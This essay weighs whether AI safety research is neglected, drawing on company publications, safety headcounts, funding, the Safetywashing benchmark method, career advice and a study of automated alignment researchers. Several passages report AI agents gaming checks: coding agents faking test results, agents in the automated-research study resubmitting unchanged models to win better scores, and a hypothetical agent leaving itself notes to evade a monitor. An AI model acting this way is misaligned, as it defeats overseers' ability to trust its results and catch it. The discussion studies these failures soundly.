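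Besides commercial pressure, they suggest that a concern with existential risk is to blame, because they think it draws attention to speculative future dangers and away from present harms. Someone with the narrow conception of safety would see the same figures as fairly good news, since companies are at least working on alignment. So the study is good evidence of which topics companies publish on, but whether those are the wrong topics depends on which harms matter most.

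### Why a missing paper may not be a missing project

Published papers are a biased sample of what companies do. Suppose a company runs 20 safety projects and 180 projects to make its models more capable. If it publishes 15 of the safety projects and five of the others, safety makes up 10% of its projects but 75% of its papers.

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke had a language model judge by title whether 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. The safety share seemed to be rising at OpenAI and falling steadily at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, which Finke's program had not searched. DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which makes its safety share look smaller. One reader thought the question that matters is how much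 of the work on leading language models is about safety, and that it can't be answered from public data because companies publish so little of that work.

Companies also withhold safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post based partly on conversations with current and former staff, expresses confidence that this happens but much less confidence about why. Many of the likely reasons are innocent. A good paper takes weeks to write, which may not seem worthwhile for a small engineering improvement. Publishing a successful attack on a model in use would help criminals.

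Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold safety research. A method that stops coding agents from cheating on their tests makes them more useful, so a company may not want its rivals to have it. A company that expects stricter laws may withhold methods that would help rivals comply, since being the first to comply can win customers. A company may also hide a method that works but costs too much, because people would ask why it doesn't use the method. Similarly, some people in the self-driving car industry described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage when Sandhaus and colleagues asked them why companies rarely shared crash data.

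Insiders' accounts of how freely AI companies publish safety work differ. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk was published, but that his experience might not be typical. Steven Adler, a former employee, had met resistance when he tried to publish work that drew attention to existential risks. These accounts may all be true, because French-Owen was mainly describing practical work on abuse, self-harm and similar problems. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two Anthropic researchers said that staff there were largely free to publish but weighed the benefit against the effort.

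A lack of papers is most informative to a donor when the work would be hard to sell. If companies publish nothing about making agents reliable, they are probably keeping their work private. If they publish nothing about harm that several companies' agents cause together, secrecy is a less likely explanation, because no company would gain much from having a private solution. A company might still study the problem quietly, though, because an unsolved problem is embarrassing.

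When companies keep their work secret, outsiders may spend years repeating what a company has already finished, or avoid an obvious problem because they wrongly assume companies are working on it.

### A count of 373 people

Staff numbers avoid some of these problems, because a company that keeps its findings secret still has to employ people to produce them. The companies don't publish these numbers either. When they declined to give them to the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to estimate them. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) called the result "a disturbing imbalance".

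The full column, published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people whose work included aligning models with human values, securing them, or preventing them from harming users' mental health. It tried to be generous, and looked among people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary fellows and people who report security bugs for a reward.

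OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none gave a better one. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number of people who work on reducing risks, because safety is part of the job in all its key teams. xAI did not respond.

Although Anthropic has an interest in a higher number, its objection is reasonable. An engineer who stops a coding agent from faking test results may not call herself a safety researcher. But if everyone whose work makes a model more dependable counts as safety staff, the number will mostly reflect how much dependability customers want. A headcount can therefore be too low for safety work as a whole and still too high for the safety work that customers don't pay for.

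The percentage of staff working on safety can also fall while the safety team grows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found that sales and related jobs rose over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's vacancies, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If a company grows from 1,000 people to 3,000, mostly by hiring salespeople, while its safety team grows from 100 to 150, the safety share halves from 10% to 5%.

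For the same reason, dividing an old count by a new total is misleading. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's filing for a stock market listing, gives Anthropic's headcount as about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Dividing 119 by 5,300 gives 2.2%, but the 119 dates from March or earlier, and the company has probably hired more safety staff since.

### Whether academics in nearby fields count

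Outside the companies, people disagree about who counts as working on AI safety. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. It mainly counted organisations that explicitly work on AI safety, so it would usually leave out a professor who studies how to make image classifiers robust, even if a safety team later used her method.

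Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that leaving out academics who don't describe their work as safety makes the field look more neglected than it is. He reasoned that the self-described safety field is small, even compared with a single academic subfield. He also argued that some work on capabilities helps make current systems safe, and that some work on current systems will help with far more advanced ones. There are so many academics, in his view, that even a small overlap with safety adds up to a lot of relevant work.

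He put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at roughly 84,000 to 103,000, and estimated the relevant share like this:

relevant share = (share working on capabilities × part of that which helps current safety × part of that which helps long-term safety) + (share working on current safety × part of that which helps long-term safety)

Suppose, with invented percentages, that 90% of 90,000 academics work on capabilities and 5% on the safety of current systems. If 5% of the capabilities work helps current safety, and 10% of all work on current safety helps in the long term, the share that helps long-term safety is (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1), or 0.95%, which is 855 people. Leech then assumed that work in a nearby field is 80% less useful than work aimed directly at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of 171 people. For comparison, he cited a review of 2019 research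 in the explicit AI safety field, which covered about 110 researchers.

The result depends heavily on the discount. One critic guessed that the explicit field's 110 people did about 70% of all the valuable work. If so, the 855 academics did the other 30%, as much as 47 people in the explicit field would do, and the discount is about 94%, not 80%. The critic also noted that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, and then two from the explicit field in 2019 alone that he thought more significant.

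Another reply said that by Leech's logic, animal welfare would not be neglected, because thousands of academics study animals. The comparison works well for research that only shares a subject with the problem, such as a zoologist's study of bird migration, which does little for chickens in cages. But some zoologists study whether fish feel pain, and leaving them out of the count would also be a mistake.

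It is best to count people separately for each task instead of choosing one number for the field. Academics who study game theory or competition policy belong in the count for research on collusion between agents, since they already know how firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. The count for tests of whether a particular company's model hides its intentions should include hardly any academics, because few have the necessary access. Leech didn't think his estimate changed the priority of AI safety much. Even with academics included, the field was tiny compared with investment in making AI more capable.

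### What money labelled "safety" buys

Investors can put far more money into work labelled "safety" than donors or governments can. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a research fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Coefficient Giving's $205 million for work on advanced AI covered roughly two years. In April 2025 Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reportedly raised about $2 billion in a single round.

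Whether that $2 billion is safety funding depends on what the company does with it. Its founding statement said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stayed ahead. To succeed, it has to build a very powerful system, and training such systems is expensive, so much of the money will presumably pay for capabilities even if the founders are sincere. If a tenth of the money went to safety research, an analyst who counted the whole round would overstate safety spending by $1.8 billion, almost nine times Coefficient Giving's total.

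AI security start-ups also attract investment. Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities for companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, announced $80 million of funding in September 2025. Other firms protect businesses' own AI agents from attackers. Both kinds of work reduce some severe risks, and customers pay for them. The investment is therefore good evidence that somebody will secure a bank's chatbot, but weak evidence that anyone will fund research with no buyer. The same is true of much of the money behind interpretability start-ups.

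The large companies' spending is also hard to find out. Anthropic presents itself as safety-focused, but The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that its draft prospectus did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research. In the draft, Anthropic acknowledged that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people, and that its returns are unclear.

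Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that AI companies report how they divide their computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety work accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

The 6% looks low for a company with Anthropic's reputation. As Olson recalls, OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research, although it dissolved the team responsible within a year. But Anthropic's figure could understate the share of researchers' time that goes to safety. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic called its estimate conservative and said that some safety research depends more on people than on computing. A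 team that spends a month reading a model's transcripts uses very little computing power, whereas one experimental training run can use a great deal.

It also covers only one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. News outlets disagreed about what a second figure, 12%, measured. Mint and Business Today reported it as safety's share of the computing power used for AI-driven research, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported it as AI-driven research's share of all the company's research computing, which doesn't measure safety work.

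Nobody outside Anthropic can properly convert the 6% into dollars. The 6% is a share of research computing in one week of 2026. The $7.33 billion Anthropic spent on computing covers all of 2025 and includes running Claude for customers, so taking 6% of it, about $440 million, does not give a reliable figure.

A small share of a large budget can still be a lot of money. If Anthropic spent a hypothetical $3.5 billion a year on research computing, 6% of that would be $210 million, about as much as Coefficient Giving's grants. A donor's money could still matter more for a particular task, because she can spend all of it on work the company has no reason to do.

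### Safety tests that measure capability

Papers, staff and money measure effort. Benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, can help show whether a problem would shrink even if nobody worked on it. Hendrycks and Woodside had relied mostly on judgement to assess whether general progress in AI would help with each safety problem. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, introduced a way to measure this. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capabilities as progress on safety.

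The researchers first gave each model a single capabilities score. They took many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that tests with widely scattered results would not dominate. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. A model's capabilities score is its value on that combination.

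In a small example with invented results, there are only two capability tests, and their scores tend to rise together. The method gives them equal weight, so the capabilities score is in effect the average of the two rescaled results.

| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capabilities score | Truthfulness test | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.46 | 30 | 55 |
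| B | 50 | 50 | −0.35 | 38 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 40 | −0.25 | 35 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 0.60 | 50 | 65 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 1.46 | 62 | 50 |

Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. This correlation compares only the order of the models, and runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the opposite order). In the example, the truthfulness test puts the models in the same order as the capabilities score except that B and C are swapped, so its correlation is 0.9. The correlation for resistance to manipulation is −0.3.

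If a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with capabilities, companies will probably raise its score as they make their models more capable, which they already have every reason to do. A donor who pays for a higher score may therefore be funding an improvement that would have happened anyway. If the correlation is −0.3, she can't expect ordinary progress to raise the score, and it may even lower it.

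Across real models, scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were closely correlated with capabilities. But more capable models did worse on WMDP, a benchmark that gives worse scores to models with more knowledge useful for making biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A model that learns more biology tends to learn some of the dangerous parts too.

Whether a model's calibration appears to improve can depend on the measure used. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Suppose one model gets half its answers right and always states 50% confidence, while another gets 90% right and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated,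 but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.09, only because the second gets more answers right. Ren and colleagues found that performance on the Brier score was closely correlated with capabilities, while a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy was not. A company could therefore honestly report better Brier scores every year even if its models' stated confidence matched their accuracy no more closely than before.

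The method has limits that matter for a donor. A high correlation doesn't mean the problem is solved. In the example, the best model still fails 38% of the truthfulness questions, and capabilities might have to improve for years before the failures become rare enough. Some failures also become more dangerous as models improve. If a model makes serious mistakes half as often per decision but people trust it with ten times as many decisions, it makes five times as many serious mistakes.

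A correlation also doesn't show what caused the improvement. The companies with the largest models often have the largest safety teams. If those teams produced the higher safety scores, safety would rise with capabilities in the data, but it would stop rising if the companies dismissed the teams. Comparing models before and after safety training would help separate the effect of the teams' work from the effect of greater capabilities.

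A low correlation isn't enough to justify funding either. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation close to zero, but nobody should pay to improve it. A benchmark worth funding also has to give similar results when repeated and measure something that matters.

Ren and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier. Since then, companies have trained models much more by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can also teach them to cheat. A safety score that used to rise with capabilities might therefore fall in newer models, so the old correlations need recalculating before anyone uses them to decide what to fund.

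### When the four signs conflict

Imagine an area called memory safety. AI agents that work on a project for weeks keep notes for their own later use, and a donor worries that an agent might leave notes that help it to evade monitoring the next day. She looks at all four signs, and finds these invented results:

| Sign | What she finds | First impression |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Two company papers in two years | Neglected |
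| Staff | 60 people at four companies who work on agents' memory | Crowded |
| Money | $100 million for a start-up that sells "safe agent memory" | Crowded |
| Benchmark | A correlation of 0.1 between capabilities and the leading safety test | Ordinary progress will not help much |

She can largely ignore the lack of papers. Customers want agents that remember things, so companies have good reason to keep their methods secret, and judging by the 60 staff, they seem to be doing so.

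She reads job advertisements and staff profiles and finds that 50 of the 60 people in the area are trying to make agents remember customers' instructions correctly. The start-up's customers are banks that want to keep confidential records out of the notes. Both kinds of work are useful, but neither would catch an agent that was leaving itself advice on how to avoid a monitor. Only ten people seem to be working on that, so the area may still need her despite the staff and the start-up it already has.

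The benchmark measures something closer to her concern. It lets a monitored agent write notes and counts how often those notes help it evade the monitor in a later session. More capable models are about as likely to leave such notes as less capable ones, and may be harder to catch. Repeated runs give similar results, so the low correlation with capability is not just noise.

She should conclude that memory safety is under-incentivised, mainly in the kind of work that gets funded. Companies pay for plenty of work on memory, but very little of it addresses the failure she fears, and better models will not fix that failure by themselves. Her main doubt is about the ten people, who may already have an unpublished method. She should ask them before she commits much money. If they have one and will let outsiders examine it, she would do better to fund an independent test of it than a second team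 trying to invent it. If they won't discuss it, she still has a good case for funding a small outside team, which could publish its findings for every company to use.

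## Whether talented people should be encouraged to do it

If the donor funds an outside team to study agents' notes, somebody has to leave another job to join it. The question of whether to encourage such moves involves three decisions. A person choosing a job needs to know what she in particular would add. An adviser, such as a career service or a professor with many students, needs to know what happens when hundreds of people take the same advice. A funder needs to know what her money would pay for that nobody else's would.

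A job can be worth taking without being worth recommending widely or funding. Suppose an AI company wants to hire an engineer for its safety team, and one applicant suits the job unusually well. She may be right to take it. But an adviser who recommends the job to all his readers will mostly produce disappointed applicants, and a donor has no reason to pay the salary because the company already does.

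### When everyone takes the same advice

Suppose 50 people work in a neglected area and 500 in an equally important crowded one, and returns diminish logarithmically in both. One more person would do about ten times as much good in the neglected area, because she would increase the effort there by 2% rather than 0.2%.

Now suppose an adviser persuades 450 people to enter the neglected area. When the last of them arrives, it is as crowded as the other area, and she would add as much in either. On average the 450 add about 0.5% each, a quarter of what the first one added. The advice was still good, because the same people would have added even less to the crowded area, but the adviser should now stop giving it.

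An adviser may not notice in time that an area has enough people, because training takes years and the area can look empty long after they have set out for it. The field is also small compared with a popular adviser's audience. 80,000 Hours has more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers. If one in a thousand followed a tip, that would be 500 people, and McAleese estimated that only about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025.

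### The case for steering people to unrewarded work

Even people who fear a catastrophe have little selfish reason to prevent one. Suppose a year of a researcher's work would lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a million. If she values her own life at $10 million, the reduction in her own risk is worth $10 to her. The work would also save about 8,000 other people's lives in expectation. Unless somebody pays her or she cares about strangers, she will do something else.

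Company jobs need much less encouragement because their salaries already attract people. Fortune (2026) reported that some applicants to Anthropic spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, which the founder of one coaching firm thought made sense for somebody whose salary would then go up by $200,000. An adviser makes more difference by recommending work that people would otherwise not have heard of or would have thought a poor career move.

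Critch's view that the neglected work would be hard and unprofitable supports steering talented people towards it. So does Delaney and colleagues' list of areas that might progress slowly without outside money, which included model organisms and multi-agent safety. But neither showed that any particular person would do better in this work. Somebody still has to offer her a job, teach her the subject and get companies or governments to use what she finds.

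### The case for company safety jobs

80,000 Hours has the most detailed public advice on these jobs. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) gives the recommendation as "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks some safety, governance and security posts at AI companies are probably among the highest-impact jobs anywhere, but that most other posts, from scaling up models to marketing them, mainly speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. It advises readers to avoid those other posts unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want the whole company to succeed.

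Company staff can use stronger models, more computing power and information that outsiders never see, so some work can only be done inside a company. One example is implementation, which means getting a safety method into a product without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders can't study this properly. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, and found that companies separate implementation from research. Companies mostly fill the implementation posts with engineers they already employ, so an adviser who sends them newcomers may achieve little.

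**Influence and skills.** 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies, but it warns readers not to take a job mainly to change a company's culture. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* is more urgent, and tells company staff that their influence "may disappear soon". One of its examples is a group of OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained commitments from it. The other two examples, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI. Leung became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. Their careers are better evidence that company jobs teach useful skills than that staff can change a company from within.

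An engineer who worries about deception may check whether training has removed it or only taught the model to pass the test. Her manager may never see the difference between her work and that of someone less careful, so the company has little reason to select for people like her. This is a good reason to encourage conscientious people to apply, even where the company would fill the post anyway.

80,000 Hours also doubts that companies can replace people as easily as the simple argument assumes. It was responding to people who excuse harmful work by saying that somebody else would do it. It argued that a job offer is a reason to think you would do the job better than the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest companies are short of good people. This reasoning applies equally to useful work, but it doesn't show how much better you would be, and the difference may be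 small.

### How a company can change its safety staff

Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against company jobs because newcomers might adopt their colleagues' views from spending time with them rather than from being persuaded by their arguments. Pay also makes it harder to leave, since it is high and often rewards those who stay. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

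People's work can change even if their opinions do not. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied to work on catastrophic risks. Later changes can be gradual, without anyone deciding to abandon the original problem. For example, a team with two promising projects might pick the one that will also help the next release, because it will get computing power sooner. If each year the team moves a tenth of the time it still spends on the original problem, it will have moved 41% of its effort after five years.

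Holden Karnofsky's move to Anthropic shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a job has changed someone's mind. He led the 2026 rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy and argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that critics see this as motivated reasoning. He may well be right, since companies are more likely to adopt measures that don't slow them down. But this conclusion also serves his employer's interests, so his holding it is very weak evidence either way.

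By contrast, senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team seem to have kept their aims, but several left in 2024 saying that they lacked support, reportedly including the computing power OpenAI had promised. People who resist a company's priorities may therefore just leave sooner. These are single cases, and nobody seems to have measured how often safety staff drift from their original aims. A researcher could start by comparing the work teams described when they hired people with the work those people were doing three years later.

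80,000 Hours advises anyone who joins an AI company to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on it, watch for changes to their role and stay financially able to quit. They could also write down before they start which changes in their work would make them leave, since that limit is easier to set before they have shares to lose.

### One person in three roles

None of this can settle what one person should do, because people differ so much in what they are good at. A rough calculation can include that:

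contribution = (value of the work) × (share not displaced) × (her productivity)

Maya has spent ten years training large models and has three job offers. The value of each job is the good that a typical worker would do in it in a year if nobody else did less as a result. Productivity is how much Maya would do relative to that typical worker. All the figures are invented.

| Role | Value of the work | Share not displaced | Maya's productivity | Contribution |
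|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company team that makes models more honest | 5 | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| Non-profit that studies collusion between agents | 10 | 80% | 1 | 8 |
| Government institute that tests new models | 6 | 50% | 2 | 6 |

The non-profit's work is twice as valuable as the company's, and others would replace far less of it if Maya didn't do it. She should still join the company, because she is ten times as productive there. If others would do 84% of her company work anyway, that job would be worth 8, the same as the non-profit's. At 90%, it would be worth 5, the least of the three. It would also come last if the honesty training did so little to reduce severe risks that its value was 2 instead of 5.

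More generally, a tenfold advantage in fit is enough to favour a job if the value of the work times the share not displaced is more than a tenth of the same product for the other job. Here that product is 1 for the company job and 8 for the non-profit job, so Maya's tenfold advantage makes the company job slightly better.

Maya could easily go wrong by treating fit and displacement as separate. The company's typical hire may be a tenth as productive as she is, but its second choice for this post might be eight times as productive as the typical hire. The second choice would then have done 80% of what Maya does, so displacement through the vacancy would be 80%. If the second choice were only a typical hire, displacement would be 10%. So she should ask how long the post has been open and who else reached the last round.

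Fit also changes. If Maya spent two years learning about markets and game theory, her productivity at the non-profit might rise to 3 and her contribution to 24, well above what she would contribute in the company job. A bad first year matters less to somebody who plans to work for 20 more years, but if she thinks the most important decisions about AI will come within two or three years, she has more reason to use the skills she already has.

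If each of the three guesses could be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of eight, so a lead of 10 to 8 means almost nothing. The calculation is more useful for showing which guess matters most, so that she can check it before deciding.

The result of this calculation depends on a person's skills, so an adviser cannot publish one answer for everyone. Suppose Tom is an economist who studies price-fixing, with a productivity of 0.5 at the company and 5 at the non-profit. He would contribute 0.5 at the company and 40 at the non-profit, so advice that suited Maya would waste nearly all of his potential contribution. The adviser will do better to teach both of them the questions, and to recommend a particular area only to people with specified skills.

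The funder's answer differs from both. Even if Maya is right to join the company, a funder should not pay for her post there. But the funder might offer the non-profit enough money to hire Tom, or to train Maya for two years before she can contribute much.

### Which skills are short

Recent surveys of employers suggest that the field has plenty of beginners but too few people who can supervise them. In Teichman's interviews for MATS Research, organisations said they lacked senior researchers to supervise juniors, even where they had the money to hire, so they looked for people who needed little supervision. They also wanted research taste, the ability to pick promising problems and drop bad ones on their own. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, by the AI safety course provider BlueDot, similarly found a shortage of people who could lead work independently.

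Meanwhile, the number of beginners is growing fast. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of material published by employers and training programmes, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. That is three to four times McAleese's estimate of the whole technical workforce a year earlier, although the two counts may not cover the same work and not every fellow will stay. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Advisers and funders have made junior safety research an attractive path, and it is now crowded because many people have taken the same advice.

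Other jobs are harder to fill. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations said they struggled to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. One to three years of policy experience could be enough. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds research managers, senior operations staff and security specialists to the list. It also cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide are AI safety grantmakers, although they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

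Suppose a junior researcher produces 1 unit of work a year with good supervision and 0.3 without it. A manager who takes on five unsupervised juniors adds 3.5 units, while another unsupervised junior adds 0.3. An adviser who wants more research on a neglected problem might therefore do better to encourage experienced managers from other industries than to encourage students. A funder could also pay senior researchers to supervise, since few academic or company careers reward supervision as well as publishing.

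This evidence has weaknesses. The review's author had been in the field for only four months and warned that much of the information came from a few organisations. Employers also describe the people they would like to hire, who are not necessarily the people who would reduce risk most. Employers may also have caused some of the shortages themselves. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claimed that there were almost no pools of people outside the field with experience of building a movement. A reader replied that environmental, labour and religious movements had tens of thousands of such people, and suggested that AI safety organisations were looking in the wrong places.

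Security is a mixed case. Nearly half of the AI company posts on 80,000 Hours' job board listed security skills. Companies will pay well for those skills, so donors don't need to. Donors might instead help a regulator or small non-profit that needs the same specialists but cannot match the salary.

### What newly rich employees may change

Money may soon be much less scarce than people. Anthropic's shares began trading in autumn 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts that at $112 billion. Other employees may have pledged about $23 billion, to which the company would add about $53 billion, according to a TechCrunch estimate in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The company matches share donations three to one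 for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff.

Most of this will probably go to other causes, such as global health. But 1% of the $76 billion from employees and matching would be $760 million, more than three times what Coefficient Giving has given to work on advanced AI since January 2024. The money may not arrive soon, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They may also change their minds, and the shares may fall in value.

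If the money does come, each dollar will do less good, and people who can spend it well will become more valuable. Somebody who had planned to earn a high salary and donate it might do more good as a grantmaker. A smaller donor may want to give now, before the best opportunities have other funders. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics, reasoned this way about his own giving in December 2025.

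New donors will also have blind spots. Transformer expects their money to favour evaluations, alignment research and moderate policy work, with much less going to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. An employee whose wealth is in Anthropic shares has a financial reason to dislike groups that want to stop Anthropic, whether or not he notices it. METR cannot take much of the money either, because it refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions so that it can judge those companies impartially.

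Work can lose its funding because it threatens its funders' financial interests, even when those funders care about safety. A donor who owns no AI shares is well placed to fund critics and independent testers. Even a donor who disagrees with PauseAI could think the field needs some organisations that a fall in Anthropic's share price would not hurt.

Leicht describes a further problem with policy work in *The Flood* (2026). He counts only a handful of AI safety groups in Washington that could absorb large sums, and thinks most of them follow the same strategy. When two members of Congress proposed federal rules for advanced AI in exchange for overriding many state laws, prominent safety groups forcefully rejected the draft. Leicht liked it, but readers who disagree with him about the bill can still accept his advice that donors should build a wider range of organisations before the money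 arrives. If the existing groups' strategy turns out to be wrong, giving them ten times as much money would make the mistake larger.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

AI systems can now do some of the research themselves, which, like supervision and money, could change what people are needed for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much these systems can do in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme published in August.

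They chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and saw the score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. The agents shared their results and were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

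The score on each test was the share of possible improvement that a method achieved. A method that raised a model from 60 to 80 out of 100 would score 50%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that improved the result on one test by making another worse therefore scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

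For all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. Their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and helped with almost every failure in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them.

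The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, whereas the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Picking the best of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winner is. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 3 points, the top one would score about 8 points too high. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and a reason to care about the result, might also have done better than these 28 people. The study shows that repeated trial and error beats expert guesses on these tests, but not that the agents have better judgement than experts.

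The agents' low cost may matter more than who won. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a person. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the computers used for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, and Anthropic's training has to deal with far more than ten failures.

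Some agents cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods the study reported was flagged. But Opus 4.8 also made the final decision on each flagged case, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor and a copy of the same model could recognise.

### What automation leaves for people

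AI will probably take over well-measured safety work first, because an agent can try hundreds of methods only if the results can be scored. Companies also pay most readily for this kind of work, since managers can see from a score what they paid for. Someone who joins a company to improve its sycophancy results may soon be doing work that an AI agent, rather than another engineer, would otherwise have done for a few hundred dollars' worth of computing.

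In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute explain why the rest of the field may be harder to automate. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. On the hardest fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong, so training an AI system to satisfy human judges teaches it to make the mistakes they miss.

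One such task is deciding what a test result implies about behaviour in situations too dangerous to try. Another is combining evidence. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of passing a deceptive model. The chance that all three pass it is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but could be 10% if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Agents that share training data and a way of thinking are likely to share mistakes, so a thousand reports from them might contain little more evidence than ten.

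These tasks will fall to people for a while, even though, as Bowkis and colleagues stress, human researchers make such errors too. A company can test an agent's fix for sycophancy, but it has no comparable way to check the agent's opinion that a model is safe to release. Review by people who disagree with one another, and who do not all work for the company that wants to release the model, is a poor substitute for a test but better than nothing.

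Chen and colleagues also point to failures that have no test yet because they are new or very rare. Somebody has to notice these failures, describe them and build a measure that a model cannot easily recognise as a test. Agents can then start looking for a fix without waiting until a team of engineers has time, so a good new test may be much more useful than it used to be. Tests of collusion between companies' agents would be a promising place to start.

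Organisations that spoke to MATS Research expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They say senior engineers get much more from AI tools because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. An adviser should therefore be wary of telling a student to specialise in running experiments on known failures. But senior researchers learned their judgement partly by running such experiments, and if nobody hires juniors, there will be fewer seniors to check AI agents' work in ten years. An employer that trains a beginner may lose her to a rival as soon as she becomes useful, so it has little reason to pay for more training than it needs. A funder who wants people capable of checking automated research will probably have to pay for some of their apprenticeships.
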